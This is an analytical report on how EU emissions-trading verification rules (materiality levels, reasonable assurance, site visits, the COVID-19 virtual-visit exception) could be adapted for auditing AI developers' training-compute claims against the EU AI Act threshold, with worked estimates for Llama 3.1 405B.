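- With 8/128 of all the parameters, it is 7.4 × 10²⁴. This shortcut looks reasonable but forgets that the model always uses the first 10 billion parameters.

**Reinforcement learning after pre-training.** In pre-training, the main phase, a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Suppose the model writes 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains on the best 10. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token, while training on it takes six. For each parameter and each token of answer length, generation therefore takes 100 × 2 = 200 operations and training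 takes 10 × 6 = 60, for a total of 260.

Applying the usual formula to the 10 answers would give 60, or 23% of the total. The Commission's guidelines on counting include discarded samples of synthetic data, and if the same rule applies here, the claim must include the whole 260. The hardware-based method can give too high a result if it uses the utilisation figure from pre-training, because chips usually achieve lower utilisation when they generate text than when they train.

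The table's one departure from the EU ETS is that it doesn't require every team member to know the industry's technology in depth. That should make it easier to use experienced data auditors from other fields, but it makes the team more dependent on its experts. The team leader therefore has to know enough to notice when an expert's answer makes no sense. Otherwise the leader would be responsible for conclusions that nobody on the team but the expert can check.

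Staff would also need to be observed more often, because someone who was last observed three years ago may never have dealt with a large reinforcement-learning phase. Repeating the written tests every year with new examples would be cheap compared with observing more audits.

### Scopes by type of training or by hardware

Activity groups for compute could be defined by hardware, with one group for Nvidia's chips and another for Google's, for example. Runs would be easy to assign to a group, because the invoices show which chips the developer used. Each group would also require different knowledge, since manufacturers have their own software, performance counters and number formats.

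But new chips appear every year or two. If each generation had its own group, firms would constantly apply for extensions, and an accreditation body might still be assessing those applications when the next generation arrived. Groups based on manufacturers would last longer. Even so, a competent hardware expert can learn a new chip's peak speeds from its data sheet, so this knowledge hardly calls for a separate accreditation.

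Groups based on the type of training would be closer to the EU ETS, which puts aluminium made from ore and recycled aluminium in separate groups because they produce different emissions. They would also address larger errors. In the examples above, using the wrong number format changes the result by a factor of two. Leaving out the generated answers changes the compute calculated for that phase by a factor of more than four, and counting all of a sparse model's parameters makes the total almost 12 times too high.

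One model often involves several types of training, so a developer could hire a firm accredited only for pre-training. The firm could correctly confirm that pre-training stayed under the threshold while nobody checked the rest. Developers can also shift compute from one phase to another, whereas a cement works has much less freedom to move its emissions into a category that its verifier doesn't cover. Training methods change quickly too, and a list of training types written before large-scale reinforcement learning would have omitted a category that now matters.

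A single scope for the whole compute claim therefore seems better, perhaps with two levels of difficulty like groups 1a and 1b. The restricted level could cover dense models trained in one number format on one rented cluster, with little training after the main phase. The unrestricted level would cover everything else, including most of the largest models. Firms could gain experience at the restricted level, although they might find few customers there.

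Specific knowledge of chips and training methods would then go into the competence criteria, which EU ETS verifiers already have to review regularly. The criteria can change without new legislation. The EU ETS also has a catch-all, group 99, for activities that a member state adds to the system, and the accreditation certificate must specify these in detail. An accreditation body for compute could similarly state on the certificate that a firm has shown competence with Google's chips, or that it hasn't yet shown competence with reinforcement learning.

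## How much error is tolerable: materiality in emissions and in a published training run

Emissions reports nearly always contain some errors. A clerk enters a coal delivery twice, or someone copies a meter reading from the wrong month. Finding every such slip would cost more than the slips are worth, so Article 23 of the verification regulation sets a materiality level for each report. The European Commission chose two percentages for annual emissions:

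- 5% of total reported emissions for installations in the two smaller size categories, and for airlines that emit up to 500,000 tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide a year
- 2% for installations in the largest category, and for airlines above 500,000 tonnes

For a small paper mill that reports 40,000 tonnes, 5% is 2,000 tonnes. For an airline that reports 800,000 tonnes, 2% is 16,000 tonnes. The airline has the stricter percentage but the larger tolerance in tonnes. If an allowance cost €70, the mill's tolerance would be worth €140,000 and the airline's about €1.1 million.

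A lower materiality level also means more checking and a higher bill, because the verifier must take the level into account when it estimates the hours for the contract, analyses the risks and decides how much data to sample.

Operators may not keep an error just because it is small. The verifier must tell the operator about every misstatement it finds, and the operator must correct it. If the operator doesn't, the verifier asks for the cause and judges whether the remaining errors, alone or together, are material. The paper mill therefore can't knowingly leave out 1,500 tonnes because that is less than 2,000.

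### Uncertainty and misstatement

Two definitions in Article 3 matter more for compute than the percentages do. One excludes permitted measurement uncertainty from misstatements. Suppose the mill's gas meter has a permitted uncertainty of 2.5% and shows 10 million cubic metres when the mill burned 10.2 million. A report based on that reading contains no misstatement. If the meter shows 10.2 million and a clerk types 10 million, the report is wrong by the same amount but does contain a misstatement.

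Where the monitoring rules require an operator to show that its meter meets an uncertainty limit, the verifier must confirm that the information used to calculate the uncertainty is valid.

Under the other definition, a misstatement is material if it exceeds the percentage or could affect how the competent authority treats the report. Article 22 adds that a verifier may treat errors below the percentage as material because of their size, nature and circumstances. For example, an airline might report 495,000 tonnes and leave out 8,000. The error is 1.6%, well under the 5% level. But the true total of 503,000 tonnes puts the airline in the class with the 2% level, so a verifier could reasonably call the error material.

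Such cases are probably unusual in emissions trading because most of what an operator owes rises in proportion to its emissions. An operator that understates its emissions by 1% surrenders about 1% too few allowances. With compute, the main legal consequence takes effect at a single threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

### Four estimates for Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, shows how precisely an outsider can calculate training compute when the developer is open about it. Erben and colleagues say that developers rarely report training compute, but Meta published enough for an outsider to calculate it by both of the usual methods.

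The model has 405 billion parameters. *Llama 3.1*, an online technical summary, gives 15.6 trillion training tokens and confirms that Meta trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for this model and a utilisation of about 40%. NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed in that format as 989 trillion operations per second, the same figure the Commission uses. NVIDIA also publishes a count of the operations needed to train the model on one sequence of 8,192 tokens, which allows a further check.

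| Method | Calculation | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple architecture-based formula | 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.79 × 10²⁵ |
| Detailed architecture-based calculation by Erben and colleagues | Also allows for the length of the training texts | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |
| NVIDIA's count per sequence | 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations × 1.9 billion sequences | 4.13 × 10²⁵ |
| Hardware-based formula | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 40% | 4.39 × 10²⁵ |

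The hardware-based total is 16% above the simple architecture-based one. That gap is eight times a 2% materiality level and more than three times a 5% level. A verifier who found a gap this large between two fuel records at a power station would have to get an explanation backed by evidence.

Part of the gap arises because the simple formula omits attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to other tokens in the same text. The work this takes per token grows with the length of the text. Meta trained mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens, but about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000. Erben and colleagues include attention in their detailed calculation, which reduces the gap to about 8%. With NVIDIA's count, the gap is about 6%. These two careful counts of the same model differ by almost 2%, so choosing between them could use up nearly all of a 2% tolerance.

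Utilisation probably accounts for much of the rest. Meta reported between 38% and 43% for different stages of training, which gives totals from 4.17 × 10²⁵ to 4.72 × 10²⁵ over the same chip-hours. Raising utilisation from 40% to 41% increases the total by 2.5%, and an average of 37.6% would close the gap to NVIDIA's count. Hardware failures don't explain much. Although a chip failed roughly every three hours, Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Some of the reported hours may have gone into work other than the main phase of training, but an auditor would need the cluster's records to find out.

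None of this suggests that Meta misreported anything, but real mistakes can produce gaps of about the same size. Some summaries of Meta's paper give 54 days as the length of the training run. On 16,384 chips, 54 days come to 21.2 million chip-hours, almost a third less than Meta's figure, so the 54 days probably cover only part of the training. Someone who mistook them for the whole run would get 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 20% below the simple architecture-based total, only slightly more than the legitimate gap of 16%.

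The opposite mistake is just as easy. Meta released Llama 3.1 in three sizes and reported 39.3 million chip-hours in total. A developer who used this total for the largest model alone would get 5.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An auditor therefore can't tell from the size of a gap whether it comes from uncertainty or from a mistake, and has to trace each input to its source.

### When a gap becomes suspicious

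Erben and colleagues would tolerate much more error than the emissions rules do. They cite research that found the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of 2, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. They think a regulator should treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance.

A tenfold limit could catch large mistakes in a notification, such as a missing zero, but it is far too loose for an auditor who can see the records. It also does little against deliberate under-reporting, because a developer that wants to appear below the threshold has to understate both estimates. If it halves the chip-hours in one and the tokens in the other, the ratio between the estimates stays the same. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't reveal fraudulent reporting. They suggest adding an estimate of hardware use derived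 from energy consumption, which a developer would also have to falsify.

The emissions rules contain a useful precedent for gaps between a few per cent and a factor of 2. When one plant captures carbon dioxide and passes it to another, both may measure the amount. The verifier checks whether the uncertainty of the measuring systems explains the difference between the two readings. If it does, both plants must report the arithmetic average. If it doesn't, the verifier checks whether the plants adjusted the values conservatively and whether the competent authority approved the adjustment.

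Compute auditors could follow the same steps, though no source proposes it. For Llama 3.1 405B, an auditor who accepted NVIDIA's count and the hardware-based total would record the average, 4.26 × 10²⁵. The analogy is imperfect because the two plants have separate meters, whereas a developer may have derived its utilisation figure from the architecture-based estimate, in which case the average would be no more reliable than either total.

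The precedent would still stop developers from simply choosing the lower number. Erben and colleagues also lean towards caution when a chip runs several jobs at once in different number formats and the developer can't separate them. They recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, although this may overestimate the total.

### What the Commission's 30% margin covers

The 30% margin in the European Commission's guidelines is a share of the figure the provider reports. The Commission allows it because precise estimates can be difficult, for example when a provider has to make them before training is complete.

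This margin is roughly equivalent to permitted uncertainty. It applies to the party doing the measuring and concerns how accurate an estimate can be. A materiality level is for an independent auditor to use, and the guidelines don't set one because they don't provide for such an auditor.

Even as permitted uncertainty, 30% is unusually generous. An emissions operator must show that it meets its limits, whereas the compute margin relies on the provider's own judgement, although the provider's documentation would give an auditor something to examine. The margin also stays the same after training, when the provider no longer has to forecast the chip-hours or the number of tokens. All four estimates for Llama 3.1 405B fall well within it, and an auditor could reasonably expect a margin below 30% for a finished run.

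The Commission sometimes uses rough figures itself. One of its worked examples multiplies 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips by a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%, which gives 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP. The Commission rounds this to 10²³. The rounding alone removes over 7%, more than either materiality level for emissions. This is harmless in an illustration, but the same rounding would bring a developer's claim of 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP down from above the 10²⁵ threshold to exactly 10²⁵.

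The margin is dangerous if developers treat it as room for omissions. Suppose a model's cumulative compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, of which 2.5 × 10²⁴ went into generating private synthetic data. The developer leaves out that compute and reports 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the emissions definitions this would be a misstatement, because the developer knows about the missing compute and has to count it, even if it argues that the claim is accurate enough because the true total is within 30% of the reported one.

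Disagreements about the counting rules can cause even larger differences. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one larger model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission wants the compute behind the combined parameters included, which appears to mean all ten, or 10²⁶ FLOP. Both totals can be measured correctly, so a margin of error would not resolve the difference. An auditor would have to apply the Commission's reading and treat the lower total as a misstatement.

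The total also depends on the purpose of the calculation. The Commission uses the cumulative amount to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. For other models, it defines training compute as only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters. An auditor could therefore confirm a total that was calculated correctly but for the wrong legal purpose.

These distinctions suggest setting separate tolerances in compute audits, as in the following illustration. Developers can keep almost exact records of chip-hours, parameters and tokens, so a materiality level of 2% or 5% is realistic for them. Utilisation would have a separate permitted uncertainty, which the developer would have to justify with measurements. The emissions rules already apply materiality to components in reports on free allowances, where the 5% level applies separately to quantities such as total emissions,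 heat and the output of each product, so an operator can't hide a large error in one product's figures within a much larger total.

### Errors near the threshold

The 16% gap does not affect Llama 3.1 405B's legal classification, because every estimate is well over three times the EU's threshold. For a run a quarter of that size, the simple architecture-based formula would give 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, and the hardware-based formula would give 1.10 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The two estimates are within the Commission's margin of each other, so a provider could choose the lower one in good faith and conclude that it had nothing to notify.

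If a reported figure can be wrong by 30% of its value, it shows that a model is below the 10²⁵ threshold only when it is no higher than about 7.7 × 10²⁴ (1.3 × 7.7 ≈ 10), and above the threshold only when it exceeds about 1.43 × 10²⁵. A figure between those two values doesn't, on its own, show which side of the threshold the model is on.

A fixed materiality level has the same weakness on a smaller scale. With a 5% level, an auditor could approve a claim of 9.8 × 10²⁴ that was too low by 4.9 × 10²³. The true total would be 1.03 × 10²⁵, so the auditor would have confirmed that a model was below the threshold when it was above it.

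One remedy is to make the rule stricter near the threshold. In the illustration below, an error is material if it exceeds 5% of the claim or is large enough to move the total across the threshold.

| Claimed compute (FLOP) | 5% of the claim | Distance to the threshold | Materiality level under the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
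| 9.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²³ | about 2% |
| 9.95 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5 × 10²² | about 0.5% |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 5% |

The emissions rules can already lead to a similar result, because they count an error of any size as material if it could change how the authority treats a report. Copying that definition would be simpler than writing a formula into law. With a formula, though, the auditor knows before starting how much checking the claim needs.

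Neither version makes the measurements more precise. At 9.95 × 10²⁴, the auditor would have to rule out errors of 0.5%, but one percentage point of utilisation changes the compute estimate by 2.5%. A strict rule can therefore work for missing chip-hours or tokens, which an auditor can count, but it can't settle a dispute about utilisation.

The auditor could require a safety margin for the uncertainty that remains, confirming that a model is below the threshold only if the estimate plus the demonstrated uncertainty is below 10²⁵. A developer that could show only that its estimate was accurate to within 30% would have to stay under 7.7 × 10²⁴, while one with independent measurements accurate to within 10% could go up to 9.1 × 10²⁴. This would give developers that want to train close to the threshold a reason to pay for better measurements.

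The drawback is that auditors would refuse to confirm some true claims. A refusal needn't lead to automatic classification of the model, because the Commission could review the evidence and decide. Making the safety margin binding would probably require new rules, since the AI Act's threshold applies to the compute a developer used, not to the upper end of an estimate.

Auditors could be less exact when a model's training compute is far above the threshold. For Llama 3.1 405B, 2% of the chip-hours is about 617,000, or about 38 hours of running all 16,384 chips. Finding an error of that size could take an auditor a lot of time and wouldn't change the model's classification. A tolerance of 10% or 20% would be enough to classify the model, and would free scarce staff for models closer to the threshold.

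The same leniency would be risky for a claim far below the threshold, such as 4 × 10²⁴, because an omitted training phase could be larger than the declared one. For such a claim, the auditor should spend less time on the exact utilisation and more on checking whether the list of phases is complete.

The claims that count as close to the threshold may also change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to doing so. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, for example, Llama 3.1 405B would fall well below it, and a 30% margin would leave open the range from 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.43 × 10²⁶. A tolerance based on distance to the threshold would adjust automatically,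 whereas fixed size classes like those for airlines would need rewriting.

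## How sure must the auditor be? Reasonable assurance and the proposed AI Assurance Levels

A materiality level settles how large an error must be before it counts. How hard an auditor must look for errors depends on something else, the level of assurance. Auditors in many fields distinguish reasonable assurance, the level that the EU ETS requires, from limited assurance, which is lower. For a compute claim, the two opinions might read like this:

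- **Reasonable assurance:** "The reported training compute of 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP is free from material misstatement."
- **Limited assurance:** "We found nothing to suggest that the reported training compute is materially misstated."

An auditor who barely looked could truthfully sign the second statement, so its value depends on how much work the auditor did.

### The work behind each opinion

Suppose a cement plant reports that it burned 10% less coal than last year while making the same amount of cement, and the manager credits a new burner. With limited assurance, an auditor could accept this explanation if it sounds plausible. In the EU ETS, the European Commission requires the verifier to get further evidence for it, which might be the invoice for the burner and the kiln's operating data.

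The verifier must also follow the data from the original readings to the final report, repeat calculations and compare figures with sources outside the company. It also tests the operator's controls, the checks the operator uses to prevent or catch its own errors. An auditor giving limited assurance might not test them.

When a sample contains an error, the verifier must ask what caused it and decide whether to take a larger sample. The contract has to let the verifier charge for the extra hours, because otherwise the verifier would lose money by finding problems.

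A verifier that runs short of evidence can't fall back on limited assurance. It must choose one of four opinions:

- The report is satisfactory.
- The report contains material misstatements that the operator didn't correct.
- The verifier couldn't get enough evidence.
- Departures from the monitoring plan leave too much unclear.

Only the first approves the report. If a developer had deleted its job records, a compute auditor working under the same rules would probably have to report that it couldn't get enough evidence.

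Smaller gaps in the data needn't prevent verification. If an emissions operator fills a gap with a method that the authority hasn't approved in time, the verifier checks that the method doesn't underestimate emissions. Similarly, a developer that lost four days of logs could assume that utilisation on those days matched the highest it recorded on any other day.

### Inherent, control and detection risk

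Verification risk is the risk that the verifier gives the wrong opinion on a report that contains a material misstatement. The European Commission defines it as a function of three other risks:

- **Inherent risk** is how prone a figure is to material misstatements before anyone considers the operator's controls.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the controls don't prevent or correct such a misstatement in time.
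- **Detection risk** is the risk that the verifier doesn't find it either.

The Commission requires an "acceptable" verification risk but prescribes neither a formula nor a target. Auditors often multiply the three:

verification risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.5. The chance that a material misstatement reaches the report is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To keep verification risk at or below 0.05, the verifier must keep detection risk at or below 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, which means missing no more than one in eight of the material misstatements that get past the controls.

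Detection risk is the only one of the three that the verifier can reduce by working harder. Suppose a power station has several thousand coal delivery records of similar size, and 5% of them are wrong. A random sample of n records has a 0.95ⁿ chance of missing every wrong one. With the same inherent risk and the same target, the sample sizes are:

| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Records to check |
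|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (good controls) | 0.31 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 41 |
| 1 (no working controls) | 0.0625 | 55 |

Limited assurance has no standard target either, but if the verifier accepted a risk of 0.2, 14 records would be enough at a control risk of 0.5.

So good controls can more than halve the sample. The EU's advice on its carbon border levy, *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation bodies*, uses the same idea. It recommends that operators rate each step in their data flow by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, then add controls, such as a second data source or a colleague's review, until no high or medium risks remain.

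AI developers could do this for training compute. For example, an engineer who didn't work on the run could recalculate its utilisation, and the finance department could compare the cluster's job records with the cloud bill every month. This would save auditors' time, which seems valuable if there are few of them.

The formula is much less useful against deception. Managers who falsify records can usually override the controls too, so control risk rises to 1. A larger sample doesn't help, because every record in it supports the false total. If there is a 5% chance that a developer has falsified all its records consistently, that risk alone reaches the 0.05 target.

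### Why emissions reports need reasonable assurance

The European Commission derives the requirement for reasonable assurance from Annex V of the EU ETS directive. The requirement exists because operators must surrender an allowance for each tonne they report. According to the *Guidance on CBAM verification and accreditation for verifiers and national accreditation bodies*, the slogan "A tonne must be a tonne!" dates from the early days of the system. A cement works that under-reports its emissions undetected gains an advantage over competitors that report honestly.

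Complete certainty isn't a realistic requirement. Verifiers work with samples, and much of their evidence makes a conclusion likely without proving it.

The legal consequences of a compute claim depend mainly on the 10²⁵ threshold, so reasonable assurance matters most for claims below it. Limited assurance would probably be enough for a claim far above it, since the provider has already accepted the classification.

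### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose a more detailed scale for audits of the companies with the most advanced AI. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover a company's safety and security practices, of which compute is only one part. The table shows what each level would offer a compute auditor and when the researchers thought, in January 2026, that it would be feasible.

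| Level | Duration | Access relevant to compute | What it could still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about training | Undisclosed runs and any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training logs, compute allocation records, staff interviews | Undisclosed runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
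| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs, full compute accounting, authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves, unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated | Possibly late 2027 |

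Compute accounting means systematically tracking how a company uses its computing power. Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon. AAL-2 still needed investment in standard methods and in ways of protecting companies' secrets. They called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, and their dates for both levels assumed that significant investments would begin soon.

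Their sample conclusions are worded like the two traditional kinds of opinion. An AAL-1 auditor reports having "found no evidence" of a dangerous capability, as in a limited assurance opinion. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such an engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some standards in other fields. At AAL-2, the auditor makes positive statements, such as that it reproduced the company's internal tests.

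EU ETS verification seems closest to AAL-2. The verifier relies mainly on direct evidence and can use samples, but it doesn't monitor the plant all year. This suggests that auditors could give "reasonable assurance" about compute without waiting for the most ambitious levels. AAL-4 would be excessive for the EU's threshold, since it includes destroying sample chips to look for tampering and is meant for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

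Cost is another reason to avoid the higher levels where possible. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000–600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 or AAL-4. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million. An AAL-2 audit would therefore cost at least a seventh as much as training a model at the threshold. An audit of compute alone should be cheaper because it covers much less.

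### "This run used the stated amount"

For a declared training run, the logs, allocation records and interviews available at AAL-2 are most of what a compute auditor needs. Brundage and colleagues are more cautious, noting that compute accounting is technically difficult and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take compute claims on trust.

Their caution makes sense for an auditor examining a whole company in a few months. An auditor examining only one run could spend the same time tracing its chip-hours and tokens to their sources. Reasonable assurance about those quantities looks achievable if the developer is honest and provides the complete list of jobs, not just samples it has chosen. Utilisation would remain the weak point unless it was measured independently.

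The auditor also needs to know that the run in the logs produced the model on the market. A developer with two similar models could show the auditor the logs for the smaller one. AAL-2 includes a check that the model the auditors test is the one users get, but this check doesn't link the model to a particular set of logs. Brundage and colleagues list "proof of training" among the tools for AAL-3. For this, a developer would keep records that let an auditor confirm, for example by repeating a few training steps, that a given run produced a given model.

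Timing is a further problem, because an emissions report covers a year that has ended, while a model's cumulative compute grows whenever its developer trains it further. An opinion that a model is below the threshold could be correct in March and wrong in June. At AAL-3, certifications automatically weaken when something material changes. A compute auditor could do something similar at any level by naming the exact model version in the opinion and stating that the opinion lapses if training resumes.

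### "There were no other runs"

It is much harder to establish that a developer left nothing out. An auditor who samples from a list of jobs can find wrong entries but not missing ones. To test whether the list is complete, the auditor has to start from another source and check that everything in that source also appears in the list.

The European Commission requires emissions verifiers to check that an airline has reported all its flights by comparing its report with air traffic data, including data from Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates air traffic in Europe. An airline that leaves a flight out of its report can't easily remove it from Eurocontrol's records. Verifiers also compare the fuel an airline says it used with the fuel it bought.

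The nearest equivalent for compute is to account for all of a developer's chips, which would be demanding. For example, a developer with 50,000 H100s has 438 million chip-hours a year. If the auditor can explain 97% of them, the remaining 13 million would be enough, at 50% utilisation, for 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the auditor would have to explain almost 99% of the chip-hours and distinguish training from answering users' questions.

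A smaller developer would be easier to check. With 2,000 H100s, the auditor could leave almost a third of the year's chip-hours unexplained and still rule out a hidden run of that size. But a developer that declares 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP needs to hide only another 10²⁴ to cross the threshold. That is about 0.13% of the year's chip-hours for the owner of 50,000 chips, which idle time and failed jobs could easily conceal.

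Even a perfect reconciliation covers only the chips the auditor knows about. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to detect major undisclosed runs only at AAL-3 and above, and at AAL-3 only if compute accounting is adequate. They also consider gaps in that accounting useful evidence, since a company that can't explain how it used its chips either doesn't fully understand its own activities or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

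### Evidence the developer doesn't control

Comparing a developer's two compute estimates can't expose fraud, because the developer supplied both. Erben and colleagues explain that without access to the hardware, a regulator can only compare disclosed figures with one another.

A regulator could get direct verification by inspecting the hardware or by having a trusted third party inspect it. An accredited compute auditor could be that third party, but not if it received only exported logs, which the developer could have edited. The auditor needs records that someone else holds or that the developer can't alter.

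Cloud companies already have useful records because they need them for billing and for monitoring performance. If a customer used tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks, it probably trained a large model. These records have several weaknesses, according to Erben and colleagues:

- They give only an upper limit on the compute used for training, unless the regulator combines them with more detailed measurements.
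- A developer can split a run between several cloud companies.
- The developer and the cloud company may be closely connected or even the same company.
- About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so EU authorities would need cooperation from other countries or would have to enforce EU law abroad.

Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to request the data themselves from cloud companies as proof of compliance, without obliging the companies to provide it. Compute auditors could go further and make the request a condition of the contract. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, and compute auditors could do the same.

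For clusters that developers own, an auditor would need an outside record of who has chips. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. But the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example could pass the EU's threshold in 24 days, so a register for compute audits would need a reporting threshold at least ten times lower than the order's.

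Chip sellers could also disclose large sales, which would help authorities find unregistered clusters. Satellite images and energy-use data are other options. Erben and colleagues would reserve the most intrusive monitoring for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud.

The most thorough approach they describe is Shavit's 2023 proposal. Chips would log their own activity, regulators would regularly inspect the logs, and someone would track chips through the supply chain so that none disappeared. In principle this could reveal both under-reported and undeclared runs. But the technology isn't available yet, and implementing the proposal fully would require governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world to cooperate.

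In the meantime, compute auditors could give two opinions in the same report, although no source proposes this. They could offer reasonable assurance that the declared phases used the stated compute and limited assurance that the list of phases is complete. If a developer claims to be below the threshold, the Commission could then treat that claim as having only limited assurance, since a single omitted phase could make it false.

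## When verifiers could not travel: site visits and the COVID-19 exception

Article 21 of the verification regulation requires emissions verifiers to visit the site at least once during each verification. They could do much of their work from an office, since operators can email invoices, meter readings and calculations. In 2020 the pandemic made many visits impossible, and the EU had to decide how much verifiers could do by video link. The same question matters for compute auditors, because a developer's records are almost all digital and its chips may be on another continent.

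### What a visit is for

The European Commission wants the verifier to use the site visit to see how the measuring devices and monitoring systems work, interview staff and gather evidence. The verifier must also check the installation's boundaries and whether the operator has left out a fuel or emission source. For example, a paper mill might have a diesel generator behind the boiler house that is missing from the monitoring plan. The generator won't appear in the files the mill sends, but someone walking around the site could see it.

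The operator must give the verifier access to its sites. If the risk analysis shows a need, the verifier also visits other places, such as the headquarters where staff compile the data.

For airlines, the "site" is wherever the company manages its monitoring and keeps the data, so the verifier visits an office and doesn't need to inspect the planes.

### When a verifier can skip the visit

Articles 31 and 32 allow some plants to go without a visit. The verifier must be able to access all the relevant data remotely, and the plant must fit one of a few descriptions. The main ones are:

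- a small or medium-sized plant that burns practically nothing but natural gas, measured by a legally controlled meter
- a small plant that burns a single fuel, with a simplified monitoring plan and quantities taken from invoices or legally controlled meters
- an unmanned site that sends its meter data straight to another location
- a remote or inaccessible site, such as an offshore platform, with centralised data

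At unmanned and remote sites, someone must already have inspected the meters in person. The operator must prove with a signed document or date-stamped photographs that nothing has changed since that inspection.

The verifier decides to skip the visit, and the operator asks the competent authority to approve the decision. Only plants with low emissions don't need approval. Even a plant that qualifies must have a visit in these situations:

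- The verifier is checking this operator's report for the first time.
- The verifier hasn't visited in either of the two previous reporting periods.
- The monitoring plan has changed significantly during the period.
- The verifier is checking the baseline data for free allowances.

A gas-fired heating plant therefore gets a visit at least every third year. Waiving visits in the other years makes sense because the gas meter is under legal control and there is little else to see, but nothing comparable exists for a cluster of AI chips.

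### Spring 2020

Operators had to submit their verified reports for 2019 by 31 March 2020 and surrender allowances by 30 April. Some industrial lobbies asked for a delay, and the Polish government proposed stopping the EU emissions trading system altogether. The Commission kept the April deadline because it considered the existing rules flexible enough, according to Enerdata's *European Commission maintains EU ETS deadline despite delay calls*. The law firm NNDKP was less convinced, pointing out in *Emission trading scheme in the times of COVID-19 lockdown* that not all installations qualified for simplified verification and that the lockdown also affected the environmental agencies.

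Britain still applied the EU rules in 2020. Its offshore oil and gas regulator, OPRED, kept the legal requirements in place but promised to apply them flexibly (OPRED, *Regulating Offshore Oil and Gas Installations during the Coronavirus (Covid-19) Outbreak*, 2020).

The disruption was small. Verifiers completed the 2019 reports almost entirely without virtual visits, using remote methods for only a few verifications in late February and March, according to Hissnauer's (2020) presentation for EA, *NAB experiences with Virtual Site Visits*. Ireland's environmental agency also reported that visits for 2019 went ahead as normal. Verifiers had probably made most of their visits before the lockdowns began. Verification of ship emissions, which came under a separate EU scheme, was disrupted more because verifiers had scheduled much of that work for March and April.

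The first lockdown is therefore poor evidence that remote verification works, since emissions verifiers hardly had to try it.

### The virtual site visit becomes law

By autumn, verifiers planning their visits for 2020 emissions needed to know what the rules allowed. According to the European Commission's *Main take-aways from the September AV Training Event* (2020), this need led to changes in the regulation and in the guidance on site visits.

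In October 2020, Ireland's agency issued draft guidance that let verifiers visit by video if public health restrictions ruled out a physical visit (Prendergast, 2020, *CA experience of Virtual Site Visits*). The operator sent the justification for the virtual visit with the verified report. If the agency wasn't satisfied, it could reject the report and require a new verification, with a physical visit once restrictions allowed. Prendergast described one virtual visit that a verifier had made by then, for the final emissions report of a site that was closing, and considered it a success.

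The EU-wide amendment followed in December 2020. Its recitals, published on EUR-Lex, refer to force majeure, meaning events beyond the operator's control. The new Article 34a set these conditions:

- Serious, extraordinary and unforeseeable circumstances prevent a physical visit, and reasonable efforts can't overcome them.
- The verifier bases its decision on a risk analysis and takes measures that still allow it to give reasonable assurance.
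- The competent authority approves the virtual visit, after the operator has explained how it will work.
- A physical visit follows "without undue delay".

Ispány (2020), in *Távértékelés szabályai, NAH eddigi tapasztalatai*, summarised the Commission's draft practical guidance for the Hungarian accreditation body, NAH. Verifiers could use live video, shared screens, time-stamped photographs, head-mounted cameras and drones. The guidance required them to guard against manipulated data and advised them to test the technology first.

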